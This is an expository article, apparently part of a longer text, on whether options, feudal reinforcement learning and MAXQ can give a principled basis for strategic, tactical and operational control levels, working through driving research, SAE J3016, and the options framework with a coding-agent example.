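# Options, Feudal Reinforcement Learning and MAXQ as a Formal Basis for Control Levels

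## What are control levels, and what must a criterion for them do?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to adjust its behaviour to collect more reward, a numerical score it receives for its actions. Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a family of methods for building agents that decide on more than one time scale, so that some choices last for a single action and others start a course of action that may run for hundreds. Three accounts of it, options, feudal reinforcement learning and MAXQ, date from the 1990s and have exact mathematical definitions. Psychologists and engineers have an older, looser vocabulary for the same intuition, which divides control into strategic, tactical and operational levels. That vocabulary lacks a principled rule for telling which level a decision belongs to, and it is an open question whether the mathematics can supply one. Perhaps a decision has a level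 only relative to how someone chose to describe the problem.

The three levels have been used most thoroughly to describe driving. The Dutch psychologist John Michon set them out in a 1985 chapter on models of driver behaviour, building on his 1971 scheme. Schaap (2012) describes them in detail in *Driving Behaviour in Unexpected Situations*. At the strategic level, the driver plans the journey, including the destination, arrival time, means of transport, route, and general aims such as hurrying or enjoying the ride. At the tactical level, the driver manoeuvres among other road users, for instance by passing a vehicle, taking a turn or keeping a proper distance. At the operational level, the driver works the steering wheel, clutch and other controls.

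*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) sorts driving tasks by Michon's scheme and gives each level a time scale. Operational actions run on automatic patterns and take milliseconds, while tactical decisions unfold over seconds. Strategic decisions take longer, or the driver makes them before setting off. A table in *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives hundreds of milliseconds for the operational level, seconds for the tactical, and minutes to hours for the strategic. The ordering is the same, though hundreds of milliseconds is more believable for a foot reaching a brake pedal. Whether duration distinguishes the levels or only tends to go along with them is a separate question.

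In Schaap's account, the scheme is a hierarchy because the outcome at one level normally dictates the tasks at the level below. The route determines which way the driver turns, and the turn determines the angle of the wheel. Lower levels can also affect higher ones. A driver who finds the left turn blocked has to choose another route, and a driver trying to regain control of the car on a slippery road has to set every plan aside. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) treats the relation more simply, as containment. A plan for getting from A to B consists of several choices of manoeuvre, and each manoeuvre consists of steering and acceleration. Containment is a different relation from command. For example, a driver's wish to hurry shapes every manoeuvre of the trip, but the manoeuvres are not parts of that wish.

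Schaap also notes that the scheme doesn't specify a control mechanism. Michon had wanted a model in which control could switch between levels at the right moments. Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau quote this request in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* and object that switching would put control on one level at a time, whereas a real driver holds the lane, overtakes, and monitors the fuel and expected arrival time all at once. Anyone who formalises control levels in reinforcement learning has to settle this question, because an algorithm cannot run until its designer has specified when each level decides.

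### The boundary in SAE J3016

The three levels are also used in law and engineering. SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full) in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. These six grades measure how much of the driving a machine takes over and are separate from the three levels of control. But J3016 draws on Michon's levels to define what the machine takes over, which it calls the dynamic driving task. This task includes all the real-time operational and tactical functions that on-road driving requires, but not strategic functions such as scheduling trips and selecting destinations and waypoints. Steering, accelerating and braking are operational, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users are tactical, and watching for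 and responding to objects and events is both.

In effect, SAE International leaves the strategic functions out because of who has authority over them, and time has little to do with it. It treats whether, when and where to go, and by what route, as the user's decisions, even where navigation software does part of the work. For a fleet of driverless taxis, it allows that software may also take over the timing, the route and even the choice of destination, in line with purposes that a human dispatcher or dispatching company has defined. Dividing functions by authority suits a document meant to help lawmakers as well as engineers. SAE International adds that the three words may mean other things in other contexts, so its definition is a stipulation for one purpose and does not claim that driving naturally divides this way.

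Disagreements appear when writers assign particular tasks to levels. SAE International lists checking mirrors as tactical, whereas Schaap includes it among the operational tasks that practised drivers perform automatically. Schaap classes keeping the correct position on the road as tactical and lane keeping as operational, though a driver would struggle to tell the two apart. Jokinen and colleagues treat selecting lanes as part of route choice, and therefore strategic, but changing lanes to overtake as tactical. Each writer sorted the cases sensibly, but without a rule that could settle a dispute between them.

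The difference between automatic and deliberate behaviour cannot serve as the criterion for control levels, although SAE International and Jokinen and colleagues both describe operational control as automatic or pre-cognitive. Hale, Stoop and Hommels published a matrix in 1990, reproduced by Schaap, that crosses Michon's levels with the amount of conscious thought a task takes. Following the route of a daily commute is strategic but takes almost no thought, while handling the car on a first driving lesson is operational and requires the novice to think about every movement.

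### Planners and executors

Builders of software agents have arrived at a similar division. A software agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a task by calling tools. It runs a command, reads a file or edits a line, and looks at the result before making the next call. In the planner–executor arrangement, a planner turns the task into a list of steps and an executor carries out each step by calling tools. The executor reports back, and the planner may then revise the list. The two can be different models, or one model under different instructions.

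Applying Michon's names to such systems is appealing mostly for practical reasons. A person who cannot read every tool call could approve the strategic decisions without reviewing the rest. An operator could deny the planner access to tools and the executor authority to change the aim. After a failure, an investigator could ask at which level the mistake arose.

Yang, Di and colleagues have the same hope for automated driving. In *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, they build the J3016 levels into the safety analysis of a highway pilot as three separate controllers. The strategic controller sets the goal of the trip, may refuse to start it, and keeps rechecking that decision. The tactical controller determines when the vehicle gets a new trajectory. The operational controller only has to follow that trajectory closely enough, and is not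 responsible for whether the trajectory is safe. It can therefore cause a loss in only a limited number of ways, which Yang and colleagues expect will make verification feasible without billions of test miles. Their results are preliminary, since they catalogue hazards and unsafe control actions but do not measure safety on the road.

The levels transfer to software agents less neatly than the shared names suggest. J3016 puts its boundary between strategic and tactical functions, so manoeuvre planning is on the same side as steering. In a planner–executor system the boundary is lower, because the planner chooses both the overall approach and the manoeuvres, and the executor only carries them out. Two components also give two levels rather than three, unless there is a reason to divide one of them. The inputs differ too. A car's operational controller receives a precise trajectory with positions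 and speeds, while an executor may receive a sentence such as "fix the memory leak" and have to decide much of what to do itself.

### A running example and the vocabulary of MDPs

Suppose a coding agent must stop a web service from crashing. It can repair the fault or roll the service back to an earlier version. To repair the fault, it has to reproduce the crash (6 tool calls), write a fix (30) and test the fix (4). Following Michon's pattern, the choice between repair and rollback is strategic, the ordering of the three stages is tactical, and the individual tool calls are operational. These labels feel natural, but it is hard to say what, if anything, makes them right.

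The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Jokinen and colleagues use it for their simulated driver, and its parts also fit the coding agent. Time advances in base steps, $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, the smallest units of time in the chosen model. For the coding agent, the obvious choice of base step is one tool call. The state $s$ is everything about the present that affects what happens next. For the coding agent, this includes the code, the condition of the service, and what the agent has learned from the logs. The action $a$ is what the agent does in one step, and an action that lasts exactly one base step is a primitive action. After each action, the process moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ and yields a reward $R(s, a, s')$, a number that scores the move. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current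 state and action. If it matters that a command failed ten calls ago, the current state must include a record of the failure.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For example, if $\pi(\text{run tests} \mid \text{code just changed}) = 0.8$, the agent runs its tests after four out of five edits.

Rewards arrive at different times, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much a later reward counts now. If $r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots$ are the rewards of successive steps, the agent's total is

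$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Suppose the coding agent gets a reward of 1 on the call that completes the repair and 0 on every call before it. If the repair ends on call 40, its discounted value at the outset is $\gamma^{39}$, which is about 0.68 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 0.016 with $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent with the lower $\gamma$ therefore gives little weight to a repair forty calls away. Since $\gamma$ applies once per base step, its effect also depends on how long a step the modeller chooses.

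The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect when it starts there and follows that policy. The usual formula defines it in terms of itself:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\bigr]$$

In words, the value of the present state is the average, over the actions that the policy might take and the states that might follow, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the repair is certain to go to plan and $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is 1 just before the last call, 0.99 one call earlier, 0.98 before that, and so on back to 0.68 at the start. An optimal policy takes in each state the action with the highest expected total, and its value $V^{*}$ satisfies the same equation with the average over actions replaced by a maximum:

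$$V^{*}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V^{*}(s')\bigr]$$

The model so far has no levels. It has one agent, one clock and one kind of action, and a policy over tool calls could produce all forty calls of the repair without any stage named "reproduce". Levels require more structure, and the simplest form is the option, which treats a stretch of behaviour as one choice.

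### Four tests for a criterion

A rule for assigning levels can be useful without being principled. The boundary in J3016, for example, is stipulated, and it serves its purpose. But stipulation is not enough if the level is to be a property of the decision itself rather than of someone's description of it. The four tests below are not established in the literature; they are an attempt to spell out what "principled" would have to mean.

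A criterion should cover every decision the agent makes. If a person must approve strategic decisions, a decision without a label goes ahead without approval, and people will argue over whether a decision with two labels needs it. J3016 labels object and event response as both operational and tactical, which does no harm because both kinds of function fall inside the dynamic driving task. A double label that included the strategic level would matter a great deal. For example, if the coding agent's rollback is a single command, that call is a primitive action that also determines the strategy.

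A criterion for control levels should assign a decision to the same level whatever base step the modeller chooses. One log of the coding agent's work might record keystrokes, another tool calls, and a third only finished stages. Reproducing the crash is a single primitive action in the third log but a sequence of six in the second. If changing the log's format moves a decision from tactical to operational, the label reflects the format rather than the decision.

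A criterion should also fix the number of levels. Michon has three, and Hollnagel and colleagues have four (tracking, regulating, monitoring and targeting). Tanida and Pöppel distinguish five, with separate levels for the sequence of milestones on the way to the goal and for manoeuvres such as passing a car. Stolz (2020), in *Selected Topics of Control & Dynamic Systems*, also gives an automated vehicle five layers, but puts three of them below the tactical layer: a trajectory planner that looks 1 to 10 seconds ahead, a tracker that corrects errors over the next half second at most, and the control of the actuators. OpenTrafficSim's *Behavioral models*, documentation for traffic-simulation software that follows Michon, describes three layers and makes only the upper two mandatory. All of these divisions are workable, but a regulator who writes different rules for strategic, tactical and operational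 decisions needs a reason for distinguishing three kinds rather than five.

Finally, someone outside the system should be able to check the levels assigned to it. An auditor or customer often sees only an agent's tool calls and their results. Two coding agents could issue the same forty calls, even though one contains a planner and an executor and the other a single policy. If assigning levels requires the designer's diagram, the outsider has to trust the designer. The six automation grades in J3016 openly depend on the designer. Under the standard, levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent. A carmaker can state its intent for a feature it designed part by part, but the developer of a language-model agent may be unable to do so if planning and acting happen inside the same network.

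## How does an option turn a stretch of behaviour into one choice?

Reproducing the crash takes the coding agent six tool calls, each a separate choice in an ordinary MDP. To treat them as a single choice, a designer has to specify when the agent may start reproducing the crash, how it does so, and when it has finished. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, combined these specifications in one definition and called the result an option. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats this definition and describes options as the most widely used formalism for actions that extend over time.

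### The parts of an option

An option is a triple $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

- The initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each primitive action while the option is running.
- The termination condition $\beta(s)$ gives the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in state $s$.

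Suppose the agent starts the option in a state $s_t \in \mathcal{I}$. It draws an action from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$, and the environment moves to $s_{t+1}$. The option then stops with probability $\beta(s_{t+1})$. If it doesn't stop, the agent draws its next action from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})$, and so on until the option ends and the agent can choose another. Since an option can stop only after an action, it lasts at least one base step.

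For the coding agent, "reproduce the failure" could be an option of this form. Its initiation set would contain the states in which the live service has crashed, the logs are readable, and a test copy of the service is running. Under its policy, the agent reads the log, finds the request that came before the crash, and sends variations of it to the test copy. Its termination condition would be 1 in any state where the test copy has crashed with the same error or is no longer available, and 0 everywhere else.

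The initiation set and termination condition also save work in writing or learning a policy, because the policy only has to cover states in which the option can run. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a robot that docks with its battery charger. Its policy only has to cover states in which the charger is in sight, as long as the option stops whenever the robot loses sight of it.

Sutton and colleagues had earlier used terms such as "macro-actions" and "subcontrollers", but they chose "option" because they wanted a single word for both brief and lengthy choices. A primitive action therefore also counts as an option, one that stops after a single step.

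### Why a timeout makes an option semi-Markov

Suppose the designer wants "reproduce the failure" to end after 20 calls even if the test copy never crashes. The termination condition above can't do this because it depends only on the current state. Failed attempts might leave the agent in the same state on call 8 and call 20, but $\beta$ would have to be 0 on call 8 and 1 on call 20.

Sutton and colleagues distinguish between Markov and semi-Markov options. In a Markov option, the policy and the termination condition depend only on the current state. In a semi-Markov option, they may depend on everything that has happened since the option began, including how many steps have passed, but not on anything that happened before then.

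*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the timeout as an internal clock and mentions a way to do without it. If the option stops with a constant probability of $1/H$ on every step, it is Markov again and lasts as long on average as one that always runs to a limit of $H$ steps. But this doesn't cap the number of wasted calls. With $H = 20$, the option has a 5% chance of stopping on each call, which gives it a 23% chance of stopping within the first five calls, before an ordinary reproduction could finish, and a 36% chance of still running after call 20.

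Another remedy is to add a call counter to the state. This makes the option Markov without changing the agent's behaviour, but the number of states may grow twentyfold. Whether an option is Markov therefore depends partly on what the modeller includes in the state.

### Choosing among options

A policy over options, $\mu(o \mid s)$, gives the probability that the agent picks option $o$ when it is in state $s$ and no option is running. The agent follows the chosen option until it stops and then consults $\mu$ again. This is call-and-return execution. (An agent could also break off an option early, but the basic theory assumes that it does not.)

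An agent that uses options still takes a sequence of primitive actions, and some rule over primitive actions would produce the same sequence. Sutton and colleagues call this rule the flat policy and write it as $\text{flat}(\mu)$. It is usually not Markov, even when $\mu$ and all the options are. For example, when the coding agent has the error trace from the log in front of it, its next call sends a request to the test copy if it is reproducing the failure, but opens the source file named in the trace if it is writing a fix. The state is the same in both cases, so the flat policy must also depend on which option is running, and that depends on what happened earlier.

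Chaining options together also produces a semi-Markov option. "Reproduce the failure" followed by "write a fix" is itself an option, but the agent acts differently before and after the join. Designers can also nest options. In *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1998), the technical report that preceded their paper, Sutton, Precup and Singh observe that policies and options are similar enough to unify, so that options could select other options to any depth. They kept to two layers for simplicity, as do Klissarov and colleagues. "Repair the service" could thus be an option that chooses among reproducing, fixing and testing, each of which is an option over tool calls. A designer could remove the middle layer or add another below it and still satisfy the definition of an option, because the definition doesn't fix the number of levels.

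### The theorem that connects options to SMDPs

In a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), actions take variable amounts of time. An SMDP is defined by a set of states, a set of actions, the expected discounted reward that accumulates while each action runs, and a joint probability distribution over the state in which the action ends and the time it takes. The central theorem about options is that, for any MDP and any fixed set of options on it, if an agent chooses only among those options and runs each one until it stops, its decision process is an SMDP.

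The proof shows that each ingredient exists. The states are those of the MDP, and the actions are the options. For a state $s$ and an option $o$, the option's policy gives the probability of each first action, the MDP gives the probability of each next state and the reward, and the termination condition gives the probability of stopping there. If the option continues, the same calculation applies to the next step. Multiplying the probabilities along each path that stops in state $s'$ after exactly $k$ steps, and adding the products, gives the joint distribution $p(s', k)$. The same paths give the expected reward.

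The calculation uses no information from before the option began, because an MDP's transitions depend only on the current state and action, and even a semi-Markov option depends only on events since its own start. If the agent reproduced failures differently after a botched rollback, and the state did not record that rollback, the same state and option could lead to different outcome distributions and the proof would fail. The set of options also has to be fixed, because revising the options while the agent learns to choose among them changes the decision process.

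Sutton and colleagues acknowledged in the 1998 report that the theorem is "not really a result", since it follows almost immediately from the definitions. The theorem is useful because mathematicians had already worked out how to plan and learn in SMDPs, and that work applies to options.

The theorem also holds for any options. An option consisting of only the fourth and fifth calls made while reproducing a failure would satisfy it as well as the option "reproduce the failure" does. The theorem defines exactly what it means to treat a stretch of behaviour as one choice, but it gives no reason to divide behaviour at one place rather than another.

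### The multi-time model

To compare options, an agent needs to know what each one leads to. For a primitive action, a model consists of the expected reward and the probability of each next state. The corresponding model of an option has to deal with the fact that the option may end at different times. Its reward part is the expected discounted reward collected along the way,

$$r_s^o = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k}\bigr],$$

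where the option starts in state $s$ at time $t$ and lasts $k$ steps, with $k$ random. Its state part gives a weight to each state $s'$ in which the option might end:

$$p_{ss'}^o = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p(s', k)\,\gamma^k.$$

Each weight combines how likely the option is to end in $s'$ with how long it takes to get there. Sutton and colleagues call the two parts together a multi-time model because they cover many possible durations.

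Take "reproduce the failure" with its timeout, and suppose it succeeds on call 6 with probability 0.8 and otherwise gives up on call 20. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the state part of the model looks like this:

| How the option ends | Calls $k$ | Probability | $0.99^k$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reproduced | 6 | 0.8 | 0.941 | 0.753 |
| Timeout | 20 | 0.2 | 0.818 | 0.164 |
| Total | | 1.0 | | 0.917 |

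The weights add up to 0.917 instead of 1 because they are discounted for the time the option takes. For a primitive action, they would add up to 0.99, since $\gamma$ applies once. Because the weights already include the discount, an agent can use the model without tracking durations separately.

Abel, Winder and colleagues, in *The Expected-Length Model of Options*, argue that this model is hard to learn from experience, because the agent seems to need the probability of every ending at every possible duration. They propose using only the mean duration instead of the whole distribution. In the example, the mean is $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 20 = 8.8$ calls, and $0.99^{8.8} \approx 0.915$, close to the exact value of 0.917. But their model applies this one discount to every ending, so it gives the quick success too little weight (0.732) and the slow timeout too much (0.183).

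The approximation also gets worse as durations vary more, which Abel and colleagues confirm, and as future rewards lose value faster. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total weight in the example is 0.449, but the approximation gives 0.396.

Abel and colleagues support the expected-length model by counting parameters. An agent that tracks durations up to a horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps has to estimate about $|S|^2/(1-\gamma)$ numbers for each option, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The expected-length model needs only $2|S|^2$, which is fifty times fewer when $\gamma = 0.99$. In their experiments, agents using the simpler model performed about as well and sometimes learned faster.

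However, the exact model is easier to estimate than the count suggests. In the 1998 report, Sutton and colleagues also wrote the state part as the expected value of $\gamma^k$, with zero in its place when the option ends in a state other than $s'$. An agent can estimate this by running the option many times and averaging the results, without learning the distribution of $k$. Abel and colleagues concede that such methods may be feasible.

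### Planning and learning with options

With these models, the Bellman equation for options has nearly the same form as the one for primitive actions. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the fixed set of options, and $\mathcal{O}_s$ the options that the agent may start in state $s$. The best value that the agent can achieve by choosing only among them is

$$V_{\mathcal{O}}^{*}(s) = \max_{o \in \mathcal{O}_s} \Bigl[r_s^o + \sum_{s'} p_{ss'}^o\, V_{\mathcal{O}}^{*}(s')\Bigr].$$

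No separate $\gamma$ appears, because the weights $p_{ss'}^o$ already include it. Replacing the maximum with an average weighted by $\mu(o \mid s)$ gives the value of the policy $\mu$ over options.

The equation can settle the coding agent's choice between repair and rollback. As before, suppose a completed repair earns a reward of 1. Once the agent has reproduced the crash, 34 calls remain, so that state is worth $0.99^{33} \approx 0.718$. Suppose also that a rollback takes one call and earns 0.5, since the service runs again but without its latest features. Finally, suppose the agent uses the twentieth call of a failed attempt to log the failure, and that the initiation set excludes states with such a record. After a timeout the agent can then only roll back, which is worth 0.5. The value of starting with "reproduce the failure" is

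$$0 + 0.753 \times 0.718 + 0.164 \times 0.5 \approx 0.62,$$

and the value of rolling back at once is 0.5, so the agent should try to repair the fault. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same calculation gives about 0.03, and the agent should roll back. In either case it compares a single call with a course of action that may take twenty, and it does so on one scale.

An agent that has no models can learn the values directly. Let $Q(s, o)$ be its current estimate of the value of starting option $o$ in state $s$ and choosing the best options afterwards. When the option ends in state $s'$ after $k$ steps, having collected a discounted reward of $r$, the agent adjusts the estimate:

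$$Q(s, o) \leftarrow Q(s, o) + \alpha \Bigl[r + \gamma^k \max_{o' \in \mathcal{O}_{s'}} Q(s', o') - Q(s, o)\Bigr].$$

This is SMDP Q-learning, which differs from ordinary Q-learning only in the exponent $k$. The agent finds $k$ by counting steps. The step size $\alpha$ determines how far each experience moves the estimate.

Suppose the agent estimates the value of "reproduce the failure" at 0.5, the agent already has correct values for the states that follow, and $\alpha = 1/8$. An attempt that succeeds on call 6 gives a target of $0.99^6 \times 0.718 \approx 0.676$ and raises the estimate to 0.522. If the next attempt times out, its target is $0.99^{20} \times 0.5 \approx 0.409$, and the estimate falls to 0.508. Over many attempts, the targets average 0.62, the value from the Bellman equation. The estimates converge to the correct values under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning.

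With SMDP Q-learning, the agent learns only when an option ends, which is a weakness. A twenty-call attempt produces a single update, and only for the option that was running. In *Hierarchical Optimal Control of MDPs*, McGovern, Precup and colleagues describe methods that learn from every step within an option, about every option consistent with what the agent did. In a test on the grid of rooms described next, these methods reached accurate values much faster than SMDP Q-learning.

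### The rooms experiment

Sutton and colleagues demonstrated planning with options on a grid of four rooms. Each room has two hallway cells leading out of it, and the state is the cell the agent occupies. The four primitive actions are up, down, left and right. An action moves the agent one cell in the intended direction with probability 2/3, and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If the move would take the agent into a wall, it stays where it is.

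The rooms example adds eight hallway options, two for each room. Each option takes the agent from anywhere in the room to one of its two hallways. Its policy follows the shortest path to the target hallway while minimising the chance of entering the other by accident. Its initiation set is the room's cells plus the other hallway, and its termination condition is 0 inside the room and 1 outside it, including in the hallways. Each option also comes with an accurate multi-time model.

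The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell and no other rewards, and $\gamma$ was 0.9. To find the best policy, Sutton and colleagues used value iteration, which starts with a guess for the value of every state and repeatedly updates all the values at once using the Bellman equation. The initial guess was 1 for the goal and 0 everywhere else.

The first goal was one of the hallways. With primitive actions alone, accurate values spread outwards by one cell per iteration, and after two iterations most cells still had a value of 0. With the hallway options alone, the first iteration gave accurate values to every cell in the two rooms next to the goal, and the second gave them to every cell in the grid. By then the planner had found a complete and optimal policy, although some values changed slightly in later iterations. A hallway option's model covers the whole trip across a room,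 so the planner could work room by room instead of cell by cell. Each iteration also took less computation, because in each cell the planner compared two hallway options, most with two possible endings, instead of four actions with four possible results each.

This goal suited the options unusually well because some of them led straight to it, so Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room. This time they gave the planner the primitive actions as well as the hallway options, because the hallway options end only at hallways and could not solve the task completely on their own. For the first two iterations, values spread from the goal one cell at a time through the primitive actions. They then reached a hallway, and from the third iteration the hallway options spread them across whole rooms. By the fourth iteration nearly every cell had a value close to the correct one, whereas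 with primitive actions alone only cells within a few steps of the goal would have had any value.

In the third iteration, the planner chose a suboptimal plan for the cell in the lower right corner, which took the agent up to a hallway and then down to the goal. An iteration later, it found a more direct route and replaced the plan.

Counting iterations makes options look somewhat better than they are, because the count leaves out the work of obtaining their models. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in Precup and Sutton's *Multi-time Models for Temporally Abstract Planning*, the agent learned the models during a random walk of 1,000,000 steps. Planning with them then took six iterations to find an optimal policy for a goal two steps from a hallway. Learning the models first makes sense for an agent that will face many goals in the same building, as Precup and Sutton assumed,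 but would be hard to justify for a single goal.

Sutton and colleagues also tested SMDP Q-learning on the same grid. The agent started each episode in the upper left corner and chose at random on 10% of its decisions. Options helped it reach the goal much sooner, even in the first episode. When the goal was in a hallway, agents with hallway options kept their lead throughout, which Sutton and colleagues think is because they explored less. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent with only hallway options did worst in the long run, since it could reach the goal only by chance while moving between hallways. The agent with both hallway options and primitive actions still learned faster than the one with primitive actions alone, but by a smaller margin.

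### What options guarantee

Sutton and colleagues call their main guarantee the value achievement property. If the option models are correct, an agent that follows the plan will obtain, on average, the value $V_{\mathcal{O}}^{*}$ that the planner computed. They contrast this with methods that merge different situations into one state, where a plan can earn less than the planner computed even if the model of the merged states is correct.

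Precup and Sutton use a condition they call "non-overpromising" to explain why it is safe to plan with multi-time models. A model meets it if, in every state, the predicted reward plus the weighted values of the resulting states does not exceed the best value the agent could achieve. Suppose a faulty model ignored delay and failure, and gave "reproduce the failure" a weight of 1 on reaching the state with the crash reproduced. It would predict a value of 0.718 at the outset, although even a repair that was certain to succeed is worth only 0.676. A planner using the model would prefer the option because of a value the agent could never obtain. Precup and Sutton report a proof that every accurate multi-time model meets the condition.

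The guarantee concerns the best value achievable with the given options, which may be less than the best value achievable overall. Suppose that if the coding agent hasn't reproduced a crash within six calls, it never will. If it chose among primitive actions, it could give up after six calls and roll back at once, which would be worth about 0.63 at the outset, against 0.62 if it has to wait for the timeout. Klissarov and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors meets a stuck door. If the robot can't fall back on finer movements, it can't get through, however well it plans.

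Adding options to the primitive actions removes this risk, but it can't raise the best achievable value, because every option consists of primitive actions. Options can instead make a good policy easier to find. This matters for anyone hoping to identify levels of control by their effect on performance, because an optimal agent doesn't need levels.

### When options slow an agent down

Options don't always make a good policy easier to find. *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues, 2013; first appeared in 1998) describes a case in which they cannot speed up planning. If the planner's initial value estimates are at least as high as the true values, value iteration has to bring them down. Each step takes the maximum over the available choices, and adding choices never lowers that maximum. With options added to the primitive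 actions, the estimates therefore fall no faster, and planning needs at least as many iterations as before.

Hauskrecht and colleagues also measured how macro-actions affected planning time in a maze of 121 cells and 11 rooms. Each macro-action was an option confined to a single room, and it ended when the agent left that room. An iteration took 0.045 seconds with primitive actions alone and 0.12 seconds with the macro-actions added, because the planner had more choices to compare. Even so, the planner reached good values sooner with the macro-actions when its initial value estimates were pessimistic, but it was slower when they were optimistic.

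They then reduced computation time by removing the primitive actions and keeping only the cells on the borders between rooms, where the agent has to choose its next macro-action. Each iteration took 0.019 seconds, and the policies were nearly optimal, although this is not guaranteed in general.

Preparing the macro-actions for this maze took about 24 seconds. Hauskrecht and colleagues then solved a series of tasks with different goals, using primitive actions only in the rooms where the change of goal made them necessary. Solving each task took 4.89 seconds, compared with 5.94 seconds using primitive actions throughout, so the time saved made up for the preparation time only after 24 tasks. The resulting policies also performed about 8% worse.

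The results for learning are similarly mixed. *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017) proves bounds on regret, the reward an agent forgoes while learning, and gives simple cases in which options greatly reduce it. McGovern and colleagues report that options can speed up or slow down learning, depending on how well they fit the task. They also found that part of the effect does not come from learning. In a simulation with two rooms, they gave a robot one option that turned it towards the door and another that drove it forward to a wall. When the robot chose at random, it crossed between the rooms more often with these options than without them.

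*When Do Options Help?* (2026) isolates the effect of making a choice last more than one step. On a grid of four rooms, it compares option-critic, a method in which the agent learns its options and their termination conditions from experience, with a control agent whose options all end after one step, so that only the duration of the options differs. With two options, learned termination conditions reduced the number of steps to the goal late in training by 23.8%. With four options there was no clear difference, and with eight the agent needed 11.1% more steps than the control. According to the paper, a running option prevents the agent from trying the others, which matters little when there is only one alternative and more when there are seven.

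## When does the higher level get control back?

Under call-and-return execution, once the coding agent starts to reproduce the crash, the policy over options makes no decisions for six calls, or for twenty if the attempt times out. During that time the agent can't switch to another option, even if it reaches a state in which the current one has become a poor choice. Klissarov and colleagues call this weakness "commitment". Also, only one level has control at a time, which is what Hollnagel and colleagues disliked about Michon's idea of switching between levels.

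Under interruption, the agent compares the running option with the alternatives and may switch before the option ends by itself. Klissarov and colleagues describe a continuum between interruption and call-and-return, governed by the number $k$ of base steps between comparisons. The agent reconsiders at every step when $k = 1$ and lets the option finish, as in call-and-return, when $k$ equals the option's length. A smaller $k$ requires more deliberation, which may be a pass through a large network, a planning computation or written reasoning by a language model.

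### The interruption theorem

Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent can't lose by interrupting, provided it follows the right rule. Let $\mu$ be the agent's policy over options and $V^{\mu}(s)$ the value of choosing afresh in state $s$. Let $h$ be everything that has happened since option $o$ began, ending in state $s$, and let $Q^{\mu}(h, o)$ be the value of carrying on with $o$ until it stops and then following $\mu$. (If $o$ is Markov, the current state is enough and the rest of $h$ doesn't matter.) The agent may interrupt whenever

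$$Q^{\mu}(h, o) < V^{\mu}(s).$$

According to the theorem, an agent that interrupts at some or all of these points expects at least as much reward from every state as it would under $\mu$. It expects strictly more from any state in which it has some chance of reaching an interruption. The argument has four steps:

1. Imagine two agents that start the same option in the same state. The first follows $\mu$ without ever interrupting. The second may interrupt this one option, and follows $\mu$ without interrupting after that.
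2. On any path where the second agent doesn't interrupt, the two agents act alike and collect the same reward.
3. On any path where it does interrupt, the second agent can expect $V^{\mu}(s)$ from that point. The first agent either happens to stop there too, and expects the same, or carries on and expects $Q^{\mu}(h, o)$, which is less. Interrupting the first option therefore never hurts.
4. When that option ends, the second agent is following $\mu$ from a new state, and the same comparison applies to its next option. Repeating the argument option by option leads to an agent that interrupts throughout.

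Interruption lets the coding agent stop before the timeout. We assume, as before, that after six failed calls the agent will never reproduce the crash, and that the state records those failures. Continuing would mean fourteen more failed calls and then a rollback, which is worth $0.99^{14} \times 0.5 \approx 0.43$. Rolling back immediately is worth 0.5, so the agent interrupts.

The guarantee depends on correct values, so an agent with noisy estimates may abandon a good option by mistake. The guarantee is also only relative to the agent's earlier policy, so the new policy can still fall short of the optimum.

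In the proof, an interrupted option becomes a new option with the same initiation set and policy, but it terminates with probability 1 wherever the agent interrupts the old one. Interrupting the old options is therefore equivalent to running the new ones by call-and-return. The higher level seems to take control back in the first case and the lower level to hand it over in the second, but the behaviour and the mathematics are the same.

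### Cutting corners

Sutton and colleagues tested interruption on a navigation task in a continuous plane. Each primitive action moved the agent 0.01 in any direction. They placed seven landmarks in the plane, one of them at the goal, and for each landmark they wrote a controller that headed straight for it and worked only within a certain distance. Each controller served as an option that ended when the agent reached its landmark. Every step carried the same penalty, so the best policy was the one that reached the goal in the fewest steps.

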